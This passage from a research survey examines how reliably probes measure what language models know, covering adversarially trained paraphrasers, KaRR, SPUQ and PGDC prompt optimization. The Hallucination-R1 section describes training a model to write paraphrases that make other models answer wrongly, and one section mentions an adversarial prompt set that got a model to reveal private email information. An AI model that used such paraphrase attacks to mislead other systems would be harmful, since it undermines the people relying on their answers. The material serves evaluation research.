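The fixed questions used one name for each thing, while the certified ones varied the names. For all five models, accuracy on the fixed questions lies inside the interval for certified questions without distracting passages, so varying the names lowered accuracy by a few points at most. The distracting passages lowered it much more, but they add competing information, so that drop is weak evidence about sensitivity to rewording.

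These certificates are also a poor measure of stored knowledge because the prompt contains the relevant text. The published version's title, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), describes the test better. The statistics do not depend on the passages, though, so researchers could leave the passages out and record whether a probe's verdict stayed the same instead of whether an answer was right.

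In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for declaring the distribution precisely. A short program specifies how to draw random prompts, and the samples are independent by design. They argue that with so many possible inputs some failures are inevitable, so a practical certificate has to be about how often a model fails. The prompts can be ordinary or adversarial. For one adversarial set, they certified with 95% confidence that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information.

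### Rewordings chosen to cause errors

A low average rate of change does not protect against someone who looks for the exceptions. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write paraphrases that make other models answer incorrectly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training favours those with higher rewards. The first stage rewarded paraphrases that kept the question's meaning and differed from one another. The second rewarded a paraphrase only if it kept the meaning and made a question-answering model give a wrong answer to a question it had originally answered correctly. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, judged whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and whether the answers were correct.

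The researchers then tested several models on questions that each had answered correctly in the original wording. They measured how often one paraphrase led to an error, and how often at least one of five did. They did not count errors on paraphrases that failed the meaning check. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter paraphraser on two sets of factual questions.

| Model answering | SimpleQuestions, one paraphrase | SimpleQuestions, worst of five | TruthfulQA, one paraphrase | TruthfulQA, worst of five |
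|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6% | 71.2% | 48.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

GPT-5 was far more stable than the smaller models, but five paraphrases still caused an error on about a quarter of the SimpleQuestions items it had answered correctly. If each paraphrase had the same independent 9.9% chance of causing an error on every question, the figure would be 41%. The actual figure is lower, so the errors probably cluster on particular questions, which a probe could label undetermined.

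The single-paraphrase figures do not measure how often ordinary rewording causes errors, because the paraphraser was instructed to use confusing styles such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. The untrained models received the same instructions, and the strongest did about as well as the trained one. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases caused Qwen2.5-7B to make errors 50.8% of the time with one attempt and 84.5% with five, compared with 45.5% and 85.8% for the trained paraphraser. Finding damaging rewordings may therefore require only a capable model and a suitable prompt.

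Yu and colleagues used paraphrases to attack models' answers, not probes' verdicts. A probe that accepted the original answer and rejected the wrong answer the model gave after paraphrasing would have worked correctly. To test probes directly, researchers could reward a paraphraser for reversing the probe's verdict while leaving the model's answer unchanged.

The same paraphrases can make a model more stable. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them, paired with the correct answers, and then tested it on eight paraphrases of each SimpleQuestions item, leaving out any that changed the meaning. The share of questions it answered correctly under every paraphrase rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly under at least one fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. Prompt-sensitive facts, which the model gets right under some paraphrases but not others, therefore fell from 32% of questions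 to 19%. After such training, a probe would have fewer borderline facts to classify.

### Who decides that the meaning is the same

All these tests depend on someone deciding which rewordings preserve the meaning. Extra spaces are safe, but a typo can turn Mali into Bali. Paraphrases are harder to judge. "In which year did the Treaty of Tordesillas receive approval?" seems close to asking when it was signed, which was in 1494, but Pope Julius II confirmed the treaty in 1506, so 1506 would be a defensible answer. Checking that the correct answer stays the same is not enough, because a question about a different fact can share that answer. For example, Charles VIII of France also invaded Italy in 1494.

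Each way of deciding whether a paraphrase is equivalent to the original has a weakness. LLMCert-C takes alternative names from a database, which is easy to audit but allows only limited variation. Yin and colleagues' search relies partly on the hidden states of the model under test, so a model that misinterprets a paraphrase may also misjudge how close it is to the original. Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, then checked it against two other language models and a panel of people. The models judged between 84% and 87% of the TruthfulQA paraphrases equivalent, and the panel judged 83% equivalent among the paraphrases of 100 sampled questions.

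Like accuracy scores, these approval rates can hide disagreements over individual paraphrases. A few mistaken approvals can also distort the measured error rate, because a paraphrase that changes the meaning is especially likely to produce an apparent error. If 5% of the paraphrases had passed the check despite a changed meaning, and GPT-5 had answered all of them wrongly, they would account for most of its 6.2% error rate on TruthfulQA, but the same paraphrases could account for only a small part of Qwen2.5-3B's 48% error rate.

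A paraphrase can also keep a question's meaning but cause the model to misread it, as a misspelled name can. A probe meant to measure stored knowledge should ideally give the same result in such a case, but one used to decide whether to release the answer should not.

In a test of probes, people should check every rewording that reversed a verdict and a random sample of the rest. They should not see the model's answers or the probe's verdicts, since either could influence their judgement. If they disagree about some rewordings, researchers can report the rate of changed verdicts with and without those rewordings.

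## Averaging the evidence over many wordings

If a probe's result depends on how a question is worded, researchers can ask the question in many ways and combine the results, so that the effects of individual wordings partly cancel out. The combined score still depends on which wordings they choose, how they weight them and what they average.

### How KaRR scores a fact

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, proposed an early statistical method of this kind, called KaRR (Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio). It treats a fact as a triple of abstract symbols for a subject, a relation and an object, such as (William Shakespeare, occupation, playwright). A language model processes only text, and one symbol can have many textual forms. For example, Shakespeare is also called the "Swan of Avon", and a sentence can express the occupation relation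 with "worked as a" or "had a job as a". KaRR uses the model's probabilities for these textual forms to estimate how strongly the model connects the symbols.

Let $s$, $r$ and $o$ be the subject, relation and object, and let $\beta_k$ be one of the wordings that express $s$ and $r$. The model has some probability $P_M(o \mid \beta_k)$ of continuing that wording with any accepted name for the object. Adding up the names avoids the difficulty in Yin and colleagues' formula, which required "NYC" and "New York City" to pass the threshold separately. KaRR then takes a weighted average over the wordings:

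$$P(o \mid s, r) = \sum_k w_k \, P_M(o \mid \beta_k)$$

The weight $w_k$ depends on how probable the model finds the wording itself as a piece of text.

A high average can still come from guessing. Asked for a birthplace, a model may favour "America" whoever the person is. KaRR therefore compares the average with two baselines. $P(o \mid s)$ is the probability of the object when the subject is given but the relation is left open, and $P(o \mid r)$ is its probability when the relation is given but the subject is left open. The score is the geometric mean of the two ratios:

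$$\text{KaRR}_r = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s)}, \qquad \text{KaRR}_s = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)}, \qquad \text{KaRR} = \sqrt{\text{KaRR}_r \cdot \text{KaRR}_s}$$

Trying every possible subject and relation would take too long, so the researchers estimated the baselines from small samples, with a default size of four.

In the invented example of the Treaty of Tordesillas, the probability of "1494" was 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 under three wordings. If their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.70. Suppose the probability of "1494" is 0.02 when the question could be about anything to do with the treaty, such as who signed it, and 0.005 when the question is about the year of some other treaty. The ratios are then 0.70/0.02 = 35 and 0.70/0.005 = 140, and KaRR is $\sqrt{35 \times 140} = 70$. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its score is above 22,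 so the model counts as knowing the date.

Suppose a model gives "America" a probability of 0.4 as a particular person's birthplace, 0.4 as anyone's birthplace, and 0.01 when given only the person's name. The ratios of the first probability to the other two are 1 and 40, so KaRR is 6.3, which is too low for the fact to count as known.

However, a large relation ratio can make up for a small subject ratio. If the probability with only the name were 0.0004 instead of 0.01, the relation ratio would be 1,000 and KaRR would be 32, even though the model's answer would still not depend on who the person was. The published results suggest that this is common. For the model WizardLM, 1.1% of facts passed on the subject ratio alone, but 16.9% passed on the combined score. If the threshold was 22 in both cases, at least 15.8% of facts passed with a subject ratio of 22 or less.

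The ratios also favour rare answers and make it harder for common ones to pass. An object with a probability of 0.01 passes easily if both baselines are 0.0001, since its KaRR is 100, yet the model would give some other answer 99% of the time. If "English" has a baseline probability of 0.3 as a native language, its subject ratio cannot exceed 3.3, so the fact passes only if the relation ratio is above 145.

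The weights may also defeat the purpose of averaging. The probability of a text falls with every added word, so a short, common wording can easily be a thousand times as probable as a long or unusual one. Using the formula as written would then give nearly all the weight to a single wording.

### The tests on GPT2-XL

Dong and colleagues checked KaRR mainly on GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.56 billion parameters. They compared KaRR with LAMA, the early test with one template per relation, scoring LAMA on either the model's top answer or its top ten. They also compared it with ParaRel, which has several hand-written templates per relation and gives credit only if the model is right under all of them. Finally, they tried plain averaging, which takes the mean probability of the right answer over the same names and templates as KaRR but leaves out KaRR's baselines.

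For the human study, three annotators wrote about ten prompts for each of 410 facts. They revised each prompt until the model gave the right type of answer, such as a place, even if it was the wrong place. Three other people scored the outputs, and the average score became the human rating of how well the model knew the fact.

To test for guessing, the researchers replaced the correct objects with wrong ones that GPT2-XL tends to produce for the same relation regardless of the subject. A good probe should accept none of these false facts. They also scored 4,100 facts with each of three paraphrased templates and measured how much the results varied.

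| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings | False facts accepted | True facts accepted | Variance over templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, top answer | 0.17 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.90 |
| LAMA, top ten | 0.08 | 64.3% | 17.0% | 5.14 |
| ParaRel | 0.22 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 0.77 |
| Plain averaging | 0.32 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 5.47 |
| KaRR | 0.43 | 1.9% | 16.9% | 0.67 |

The figures for true facts are derived from the published gap between the two acceptance rates. For plain averaging, the paper gives a variance of 2.34 and a standard deviation of 5.47. These two numbers appear to be swapped, since 2.34 squared is 5.48, so the table uses 5.47 as the variance.

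KaRR agreed best with the human ratings, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.43. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of facts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, KaRR put about 72% of pairs in the same order as the annotators did, compared with 66% for plain averaging. The published p-value of 0.03 is puzzling, because a correlation this strong across 410 facts should have a p-value far below 0.001. The researchers may have calculated it on smaller groups.

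The human rating is itself an average over wordings, so the study shows that KaRR predicts how often GPT2-XL answers correctly when people vary the prompt. This is useful, but it is not independent evidence of what the model knows. Dong and colleagues also used human judgement to set the threshold of 22, choosing it so that KaRR would accept the same share of a sample of 200 facts as people did.

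They also report that KaRR rejected 95% of the facts with human ratings below 0.5. But with this threshold it rejected about 88% of the facts in their main assessment of GPT2-XL, and rejecting that share at random would also reject about 88% of the unknown facts.

Plain averaging accepted none of the false facts, which was better than KaRR. This is surprising, because the wrong answers were the kind that KaRR's subject ratio should penalize. The threshold for plain averaging was an average probability of 0.13, which GPT2-XL may rarely have reached with any answer. Plain averaging also accepted fewer than half as many true facts as KaRR, so it was stricter overall and not clearly better at telling true from false. Neither result covers wrong answers that a model associates with one particular subject, such as "BMW" for the maker of the Volvo B58. Such an answer would have a high subject ratio.

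The variance results are harder to interpret. They appear to describe each method's overall score, the percentage of facts it counts as known, and a method could classify many individual facts differently without changing that percentage. ParaRel and the top-answer version of LAMA also count few facts as known, which leaves their scores less room to vary.

Dong and colleagues scored 20 models using the threshold they had fitted to GPT2-XL. The share of facts known rose from 12.4% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to 14.6% for the 65-billion-parameter version. Alpaca, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, scored 8.2%, compared with 13.9% for the original. The researchers took this as a sign that such training can make a model's knowledge less reliable. The training may equally have changed how the model spreads its probabilities over sentence fragments, in which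 case a threshold fitted to another model would be unsuitable for Alpaca.

Some wordings also test more than the fact in question. LLaMA continued "William Shakespeare worked as a" with "playwright", but it described the Swan of Avon as a British cargo ship. The second answer shows that the model did not connect the nickname with Shakespeare, but it is weak evidence about whether the model knows his occupation. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024) raises this objection to prompt-based tests in general, since their scores mix knowledge of a fact with the ability to understand the prompt. Averaging over more wordings does not separate the two.

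### Rephrasing when only the answers are visible

KaRR needs the right answer and the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Without either, a researcher can still rephrase the question, collect an answer to each version and measure how well the answers agree. *Just rephrase it!* (Yang and Chen, 2024) proposed rephrasing rules simple enough for people to memorize, and *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process.

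SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification) starts with a single request to a language model for $k$ paraphrases of the question. The model under test then answers the original question $x_0$ and each paraphrase $x_i$, often at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. A similarity function $S$ compares the original answer $y_0$ with each of the others:

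$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, S(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_i = S(x_0, x_i)$$

The weights reduce the influence of paraphrases that stray far from the original question. A probe can use $c$ as its score.

In one example, GPT-3 had to say whether Jay-Z would turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It wrongly answered "No", with a probability of 92%. Repeating the question would usually produce "No" again, which would look like confidence. But four paraphrases produced two answers of "Yes" and two of "No", so SPUQ's score was 0.50, the share that matched the original answer.

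With $k$ paraphrases, the method takes $k + 2$ requests, one to write the paraphrases and $k + 1$ to answer. Gao and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at about five paraphrases, or seven requests. The answering requests can run in parallel, so the delay grows less than the number of requests.

SPUQ was tested on five models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and four sets of questions. It roughly halved expected calibration error compared with existing methods. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Rewording accounted for only part of the improvement, because SPUQ could also raise the temperature, which makes answers more varied and lowers the confidence of an overconfident model.

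In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) better isolated the effect of rewording by keeping the number of answers and the temperature fixed. For each of 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, they used the spread of GPT-3.5's answers to predict whether it would be right. The table shows the AUROC when they divided 6 or 12 answers equally among different numbers of wordings.

| Answers in total | 1 wording | 2 wordings | 3 wordings | 4 wordings | 6 wordings |
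|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.790 | 0.829 | 0.843 | – | 0.849 |
| 12 | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.864 | 0.874 | 0.864 |

Six wordings with one answer each did slightly better than twelve answers to a single wording. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, six wordings raised the AUROC from 0.668 to 0.696. At least for this model, additional requests therefore help more when they change the wording than when they repeat the question.

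The advantage looks smaller in a newer and broader comparison. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 methods on models including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with five answers per question for each sampling method. Over three sets of open-ended questions, SPUQ's average AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.783 for the best method that repeated the original question and 0.761 for semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups.

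These methods also compare answers in different ways, which affects the results. SPUQ used a general measure of similarity in meaning, while the best methods used a model trained to detect whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The fairest comparison for SPUQ is a method that repeats the question and uses the same similarity measure. That method averaged 0.765, so rewording may have added about one point. For GPT-5-mini, SPUQ was the best of the 11 sampling methods on two of the three sets and among the weaker ones on the third.

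Asking the model for several candidate answers with a probability for each, and averaging over five attempts, reached 0.825 without any rewording. A model's output therefore contains useful signals besides agreement between answers.

*Inv-Entropy* (2025) works backwards, estimating how much the questions that could lead to a given answer vary. It compares the pattern of similarities among the wordings with that among the answers. Its published results were the best on several datasets, but in Wang and Zhang's comparison it had the lowest AUROC of the sampling methods, at 0.756. But it had the lowest calibration error of those methods, though this depends partly on how the researchers converted its scores to confidence values.

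### When averaging makes a probe less stable

Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether averaging keeps a result stable when a question is reworded. They used conformal prediction with a 90% target to select a set of plausible options for each multiple-choice question. They then counted how many options entered or left the set after rewording, and averaged this count over five datasets with Qwen3-8B.

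| Score | One wording | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own option probabilities | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Trained hidden-state classifier | 0.203 | 0.171 |

Averaging the model's own probabilities made the sets less stable, perhaps partly because it also made them smaller. Sets from a single wording held 2.9 of the six options on average, compared with 2.0 after averaging. On one dataset the single-wording sets held nearly every option, which left little room for them to change. The averaged sets also missed the 90% target, containing the right answer only 86% of the time.

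With the classifier, averaging reduced the changes by 16%. Most of the improvement came from the classifier itself, which was much more stable than the raw probabilities even with a single wording. But the classifier needs labelled training questions and access to hidden states, so it lacks the main advantage of methods that use only answers.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives a more general reason why averaging can fail. Averaging replaces the bias of one wording with the average bias of several, which helps only if the other biases are smaller or cancel out. In the study, they did not cancel. One of the researchers also judged that 32% of the paraphrases changed the robot's task, although a language model had approved them. Instructions for robots may be easier to distort than short factual questions, but a probe that averages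 over faulty paraphrases partly measures answers to other questions.

### What a middling score can mean

Two models can have the same average for different reasons. Suppose one is equally unsure under each of three wordings, giving the right date for the treaty with probability 0.6 each time. Another has the probabilities from the earlier example, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, which also average 0.6 if each wording counts equally. This second model is close to certain under one wording and usually wrong under another, so it may know the date by Yin and colleagues' lenient standard.

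The spread of the answers shows the difference. If $p_j$ is the probability of a right answer under wording $j$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over $m$ wordings, the total variance of right and wrong answers splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} p_j(1-p_j)}_{\text{within wordings}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} (p_j-\bar{p})^2}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

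The total uncertainty is 0.24 for both models. For the steady model, all of it lies within wordings. For the other, 0.153 lies within wordings and 0.087 between them, so about a third of its uncertainty comes from how the question is phrased.

Cox and colleagues split the variance in the same way but without an answer key, by representing answers as vectors and measuring the distances between them. They call the share of the variance that comes from differences between wordings the prompt sensitivity ratio. This ratio was higher for Llama 2-Chat than for its base model, and they concluded that the additional training had made the model more sensitive to phrasing.

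That ratio has a flaw, however. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator. The ratio is therefore 0.5 when every answer to a question is the same, even though the wording made no difference. A chat model that gives identical answers more often could have a higher average for this reason alone. The AUROC results on TriviaQA are better evidence for their conclusion. Spreading 12 answers over six wordings raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat model, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base model.

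Some averages completely hide disagreement between answers. One variant of SPUQ averages the model's confidence in each of its answers instead of comparing the answers. In the Jay-Z example, GPT-3 answered "No" three times and "Yes" twice, but its five probabilities were between 83% and 97%, so their average is 92%. Prompt Ensembles, a method by Zollo and Zemel that *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes, also averages the likelihood of whatever answer each wording produces, so it misses disagreement in the same way.

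Comparing the answers solves this problem but not the opposite one, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. If GPT-3 had answered "No" to all four paraphrases, SPUQ would have given that wrong answer a score of 1. KaRR avoids this mistake because it scores the right answer, which someone has to supply.

It takes at least two answers per wording to tell whether answers differ because of the wording or because of random sampling. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, the most effective way to divide six answers was one answer to each of six wordings, which doesn't allow the two causes to be separated. When they divided 12 of GPT-3.5's answers, the highest AUROC came from three answers to each of four wordings on TriviaQA and from two answers to each of six wordings on Natural Questions. Both of these divisions allow the causes to be separated.

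## Searching for the wording that best draws out an answer

When a probe averages over wordings, every wording that fails lowers the score. Yin and colleagues use a lenient standard that requires only one successful wording, so the difficulty is finding it. They automated the search with an algorithm called PGDC (projected gradient descent with constraints), which starts from an ordinary question and changes it step by step to make the right answer more likely, while trying to preserve the meaning.

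### How PGDC changes a question

Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a vector called an embedding. Swapping one word for another is an abrupt change, but an embedding can move by tiny amounts. PGDC therefore works on the embeddings. At each step it calculates which small change would reduce a loss fastest, and moves the vectors in that direction. For an altered prompt $X$ that began as the question $Q$, the loss is

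$$\Phi(X) = L(X) + \lambda_1 R(X,Q) + \lambda_2\, \delta(X)$$

The term $L$ is low when the model is likely to write the right answer:

$$L(X) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \min_{j} \; \big[-\log P(O_{j:j+k} = a)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ contains the accepted names for the answer, $O$ is the model's output and $k$ is the length of the name $a$. The formula uses the most probable name at its most probable position in the output, so the model can write a few words before it answers. However, $L$ is just as low if the model only mentions the answer in a list of possibilities.

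The term $R$ penalizes drift in meaning. PGDC adds an end-of-text marker to the prompt, takes the model's final-layer hidden state $h$, and measures how far it has moved from the hidden state for the original question:

$$R(X,Q) = \lVert h(X) - h(Q) \rVert_2$$

The term $\delta$ keeps the vectors close to real tokens. It adds up the distance from each vector $\hat{x}_i$ in the prompt to the nearest embedding $e_v$ in the vocabulary $V$:

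$$\delta(X) = \sum_i \min_{v \in V} \lVert \hat{x}_i - e_v \rVert_2$$

Suppose a change to the question about the Treaty of Tordesillas raises the probability of "1494" from 0.2 to 0.7. $L$ falls from 1.61 to 0.36, so the new prompt has a lower total loss only if the two penalties together rise by less than 1.25. The weight $\lambda_1$ therefore determines how much the prompt's meaning can change for a given gain in the answer's probability. Yin and colleagues list $\lambda_2$ as 0.01 in their table of settings but omit $\lambda_1$.

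After each step, PGDC replaces any vector within a set distance of a token's embedding with that embedding. The search runs for 25 rounds, although 15 were enough for most LLaMA2 questions in one test. The published pseudocode does not replace the remaining vectors at the end, so a finished prompt could contain some that match no token. If a fact has several wordings, PGDC runs a separate search from each and counts the fact as known if any search succeeds.

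### Results on true and false facts

Yin and colleagues tested four models released between 2019 and 2023, so the scores are now mainly useful for judging the method. They took the true facts from ParaRel and from KAssess, the larger collection that Dong and colleagues built for KaRR. Two other datasets served as controls. CounterFact pairs real subjects with wrong answers, such as Adobe as the creator of IBM Connections, and ALCUNA contains questions about invented organisms. The table shows the percentage of facts for which each method drew out the target answer.

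| Model | Facts | One plain wording | Best of several plain wordings | Best of several with solved examples | PGDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 (7B) | ParaRel | 34.4 | 54.8 | 67.0 | 71.4 |
| LLaMA2 (7B) | KAssess | 23.7 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 69.8 |
| LLaMA2 (7B) | CounterFact (false) | 1.3 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| LLaMA2 (7B) | ALCUNA (invented) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-J (6B) | ParaRel | 23.2 | 40.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
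| GPT-J (6B) | CounterFact (false) | 1.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 (0.8B) | ParaRel | 9.3 | 18.2 | 20.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-2 (0.8B) | KAssess | 4.0 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-2 (0.8B) | CounterFact (false) | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

With LLaMA2, PGDC drew out roughly twice as many ParaRel facts as one plain wording did, and nearly three times as many KAssess facts. But PGDC gets several attempts, so it is fairer to compare it with the best of several plain wordings. Its advantage then shrinks to 17 percentage points on ParaRel and 20 on KAssess.

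Solved examples came close to PGDC on ParaRel without any optimization, and the two methods tied at 70% for Vicuna, the fourth model. The examples also drew out more false answers in the CounterFact test, but this comparison is unfair because the examples were themselves false statements from the same dataset, such as one naming IBM as the creator of a version of Windows. They may have encouraged the model to answer wrongly.

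### Can the search plant the answer?

PGDC uses the right answer to adjust the prompt, so the prompt could supply the information PGDC appears to find in the model. An unconstrained search of this kind can make a model write almost anything. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for prefixes of up to ten tokens to add to Wikipedia passages. At least 97% of the time, they found one that made the true next token the model's top choice. Prefixes of four tokens or fewer could sometimes do the same for tokens that had been among the model's least likely.

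Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that an optimized prompt can itself carry enough information to supply the answers. One token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, enough to identify any one-token answer.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that this is a practical problem. They studied methods that optimize a prompt for each type of fact using some facts of that type, then test it on others. Their own method drew some correct answers even from a network with random parameters, which cannot have stored any facts, mostly by steering the network towards the most common answer. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, had found a prompt that made the language model BERT give "bishop" as the position held by every person in the test.

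Yin and colleagues tested PGDC on the false facts rather than on a random network, and ran AutoPrompt on the same facts for comparison. AutoPrompt drew out 88% of the false answers from LLaMA2 and 92% from GPT-2, while PGDC drew out about 3% from each. This is strong evidence that PGDC cannot make a model produce arbitrary answers.

CounterFact is also a reasonable test of whether PGDC steers models towards common answers. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced the dataset, each false answer comes from a weighted sample of the answers to other facts of the same type. If PGDC pushed models towards "French" for every question about a native language, it should have drawn out many false answers too.

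The false facts are a weaker control for educated guesses, because true answers are easier to guess. A model that has never encountered a particular person with a Korean name may still favour Korean as their native language. The same paper on CounterFact reports that GPT-2, in the size Yin and colleagues used, gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in only 24% of cases.

Suppose a search can multiply the odds of any answer by ten. A true answer with a probability of 10% would rise to 53%, while a false answer with a probability of 0.1% would rise only to 1%. The search would appear to reveal what the model knows, even though it multiplied the odds of both answers equally. A better control would use false answers that start with the same probability as the true ones, including errors to which the model already assigns a high probability, such as "BMW" for the maker of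 the Volvo B58.

ALCUNA is even weaker. One of its questions asks for the body length of the "Leuciaiaivea", and the target answer is 8.1 cm. A model is so unlikely to write this exact figure that we can learn little about the search from a score of zero.

### Who checks the meaning?

The constraint on meaning is the main safeguard against planting, but it depends on the hidden states of the model under test. Next-token training does not require a model's hidden state at an end-of-text marker to summarize the prompt. The scale of hidden states also differs between models, so the same $\lambda_1$ can constrain one model's prompts more tightly than another's. A difference in PGDC scores may therefore reflect how far each model's prompts could drift, as well as what the models know. Measuring the distance with a separate model would at least apply the same standard to all of them.

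Three college students checked 200 of the ParaRel prompts by hand. They judged that 80.5% of prompts preserved the meaning for GPT-2, 83.3% for LLaMA2, 85.1% for GPT-J and 86.2% for Vicuna. Their agreement was moderate to good, with a kappa of 0.64. The instructions allowed harmless gibberish as long as both texts still tested the same knowledge.

These error rates are large compared with some of the gains. About 16.7% of LLaMA2's prompts changed the meaning, and PGDC's advantage over the best plain wording on ParaRel was 16.6 points. If every altered prompt succeeded where the plain wordings had failed, the altered prompts could account for the entire advantage. The real share is probably smaller, but Yin and colleagues do not report success rates for only the prompts that kept their meaning.

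A prompt can also ask about the same fact while giving away part of the answer. PGDC changed "Isatis tinctoria is a source of", whose answer is "indigo", to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye". The new prompt reveals that the answer is a dye, though Yin and colleagues present it as an example of leaving the model room to reason. A model could now answer "indigo" because indigo is a famous natural dye, without knowing anything about the plant. To test for this, researchers could replace the plant in the optimized prompt with madder, which yields a red dye. If the model still answers "indigo", its answer depends mostly on the hint.

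### The jump in GPT-2's score

GPT-2 is the hardest case for PGDC. On ParaRel, it scored 9% with one plain wording, 18% with several, 20% with solved examples and 48% with PGDC. GPT-J, which is nearly eight times as large, scored 56%. If these figures measure knowledge, GPT-2 knew 85% as many of the facts as GPT-J did. On KAssess, however, GPT-2 scored only about half as high as GPT-J, 25% compared with 49%.

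Yin and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has a fair amount of knowledge but is too sensitive to prompts to show it. They may be right, since a prompt's format can make small models fail. In another published example, PGDC succeeded mainly by replacing the first word of the prompt with a marker for the start of a text, which contains no information about the answer.

Changes in meaning cannot explain the whole jump either. The students found that 19.5% of GPT-2's prompts had changed meaning, so these could account for at most 19.5 of the 29.5 points that PGDC gained over the best plain wording. The remaining 10 points could come from hints that the students accepted, or from weak associations that the search strengthened. The false facts do not rule out either explanation, because a hint may work only when the model already slightly associates the subject with the answer.

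Another result casts doubt on GPT-2's scores. Yin and colleagues also used PGDC on 30 subjects from MMLU, with the answer options removed. On questions about human aging, GPT-2 scored 29%, while the four larger models scored between 4% and 10%. The 29% might be a misplaced decimal point, since 2.9% would be in line with most of GPT-2's other scores. If it is correct, it is hard to interpret as knowledge.

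GPT-2's 48% is therefore better evidence that the model had some association between subject and answer than that it knew nearly half the facts. Yin and colleagues warn that the meaning of prompts may change more often for weak models. Running PGDC on a randomly initialized GPT-2 would show how much of the score requires no knowledge.

### What a best case can and cannot tell

In principle, searching for the best wording solves the problem of instability completely. With $Q$ now standing for the set of all wordings, the score is

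$$\max_{q \in Q} P(a \mid q)$$

This number is the same whichever wording the researcher starts with, because every wording belongs to the same set. In practice, PGDC searches only near its starting point, so different starting wordings can lead to different results. It can also lose an answer that the starting wording drew out. On CounterFact, it drew out slightly fewer false answers from GPT-2 than the plain wordings it started from. Pooling the searches from several paraphrases makes the result more stable, but running them separately and comparing their results would show how much the outcome still depends on the starting wording.

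A model's accuracy with its best wording is a poor guide to the accuracy users will get. *State of What Art?* (2024) compared models' best and average accuracy over many paraphrased instructions. On a task that involved finding rhymes, two models tied for first place with a best accuracy of 0.74 but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. The paper recommends the best score for developers who can use one chosen instruction throughout an application, and the average for judging how robust a model is to different phrasings.

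Even those developers could not use PGDC's prompts to find answers they did not already have, because the search optimizes a separate prompt for each fact and needs the answer to do so. For the same reason, they could not use PGDC to decide whether a model should abstain from a new question. It is better suited to estimating how much knowledge prompts might draw out of a model under favourable conditions. Because it needs gradients, it works only on models whose parameters are available.

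Researchers can approach the best case without optimizing a prompt towards the answer. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual probing, suggests that optimized paraphrases may work better because they resemble the text a model was trained on. Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding uses that resemblance directly by including Wikipedia passages. A passage may make the answer easier to guess, but no search has adjusted it to produce that answer. Users can also get some of the benefit of a better prompt by letting the model reason before it answers. Calderon and colleagues found that this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

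### Searching for questions instead of wordings

PGDC keeps the fact fixed and searches for a wording. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) introduces a method, KBD, that instead searches for questions a model can or cannot answer, without using an answer key. A stronger model, GLM-4-9B, writes the questions, the model under test answers them, and reinforcement learning guides the choice of questions.

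The reward depends on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens:

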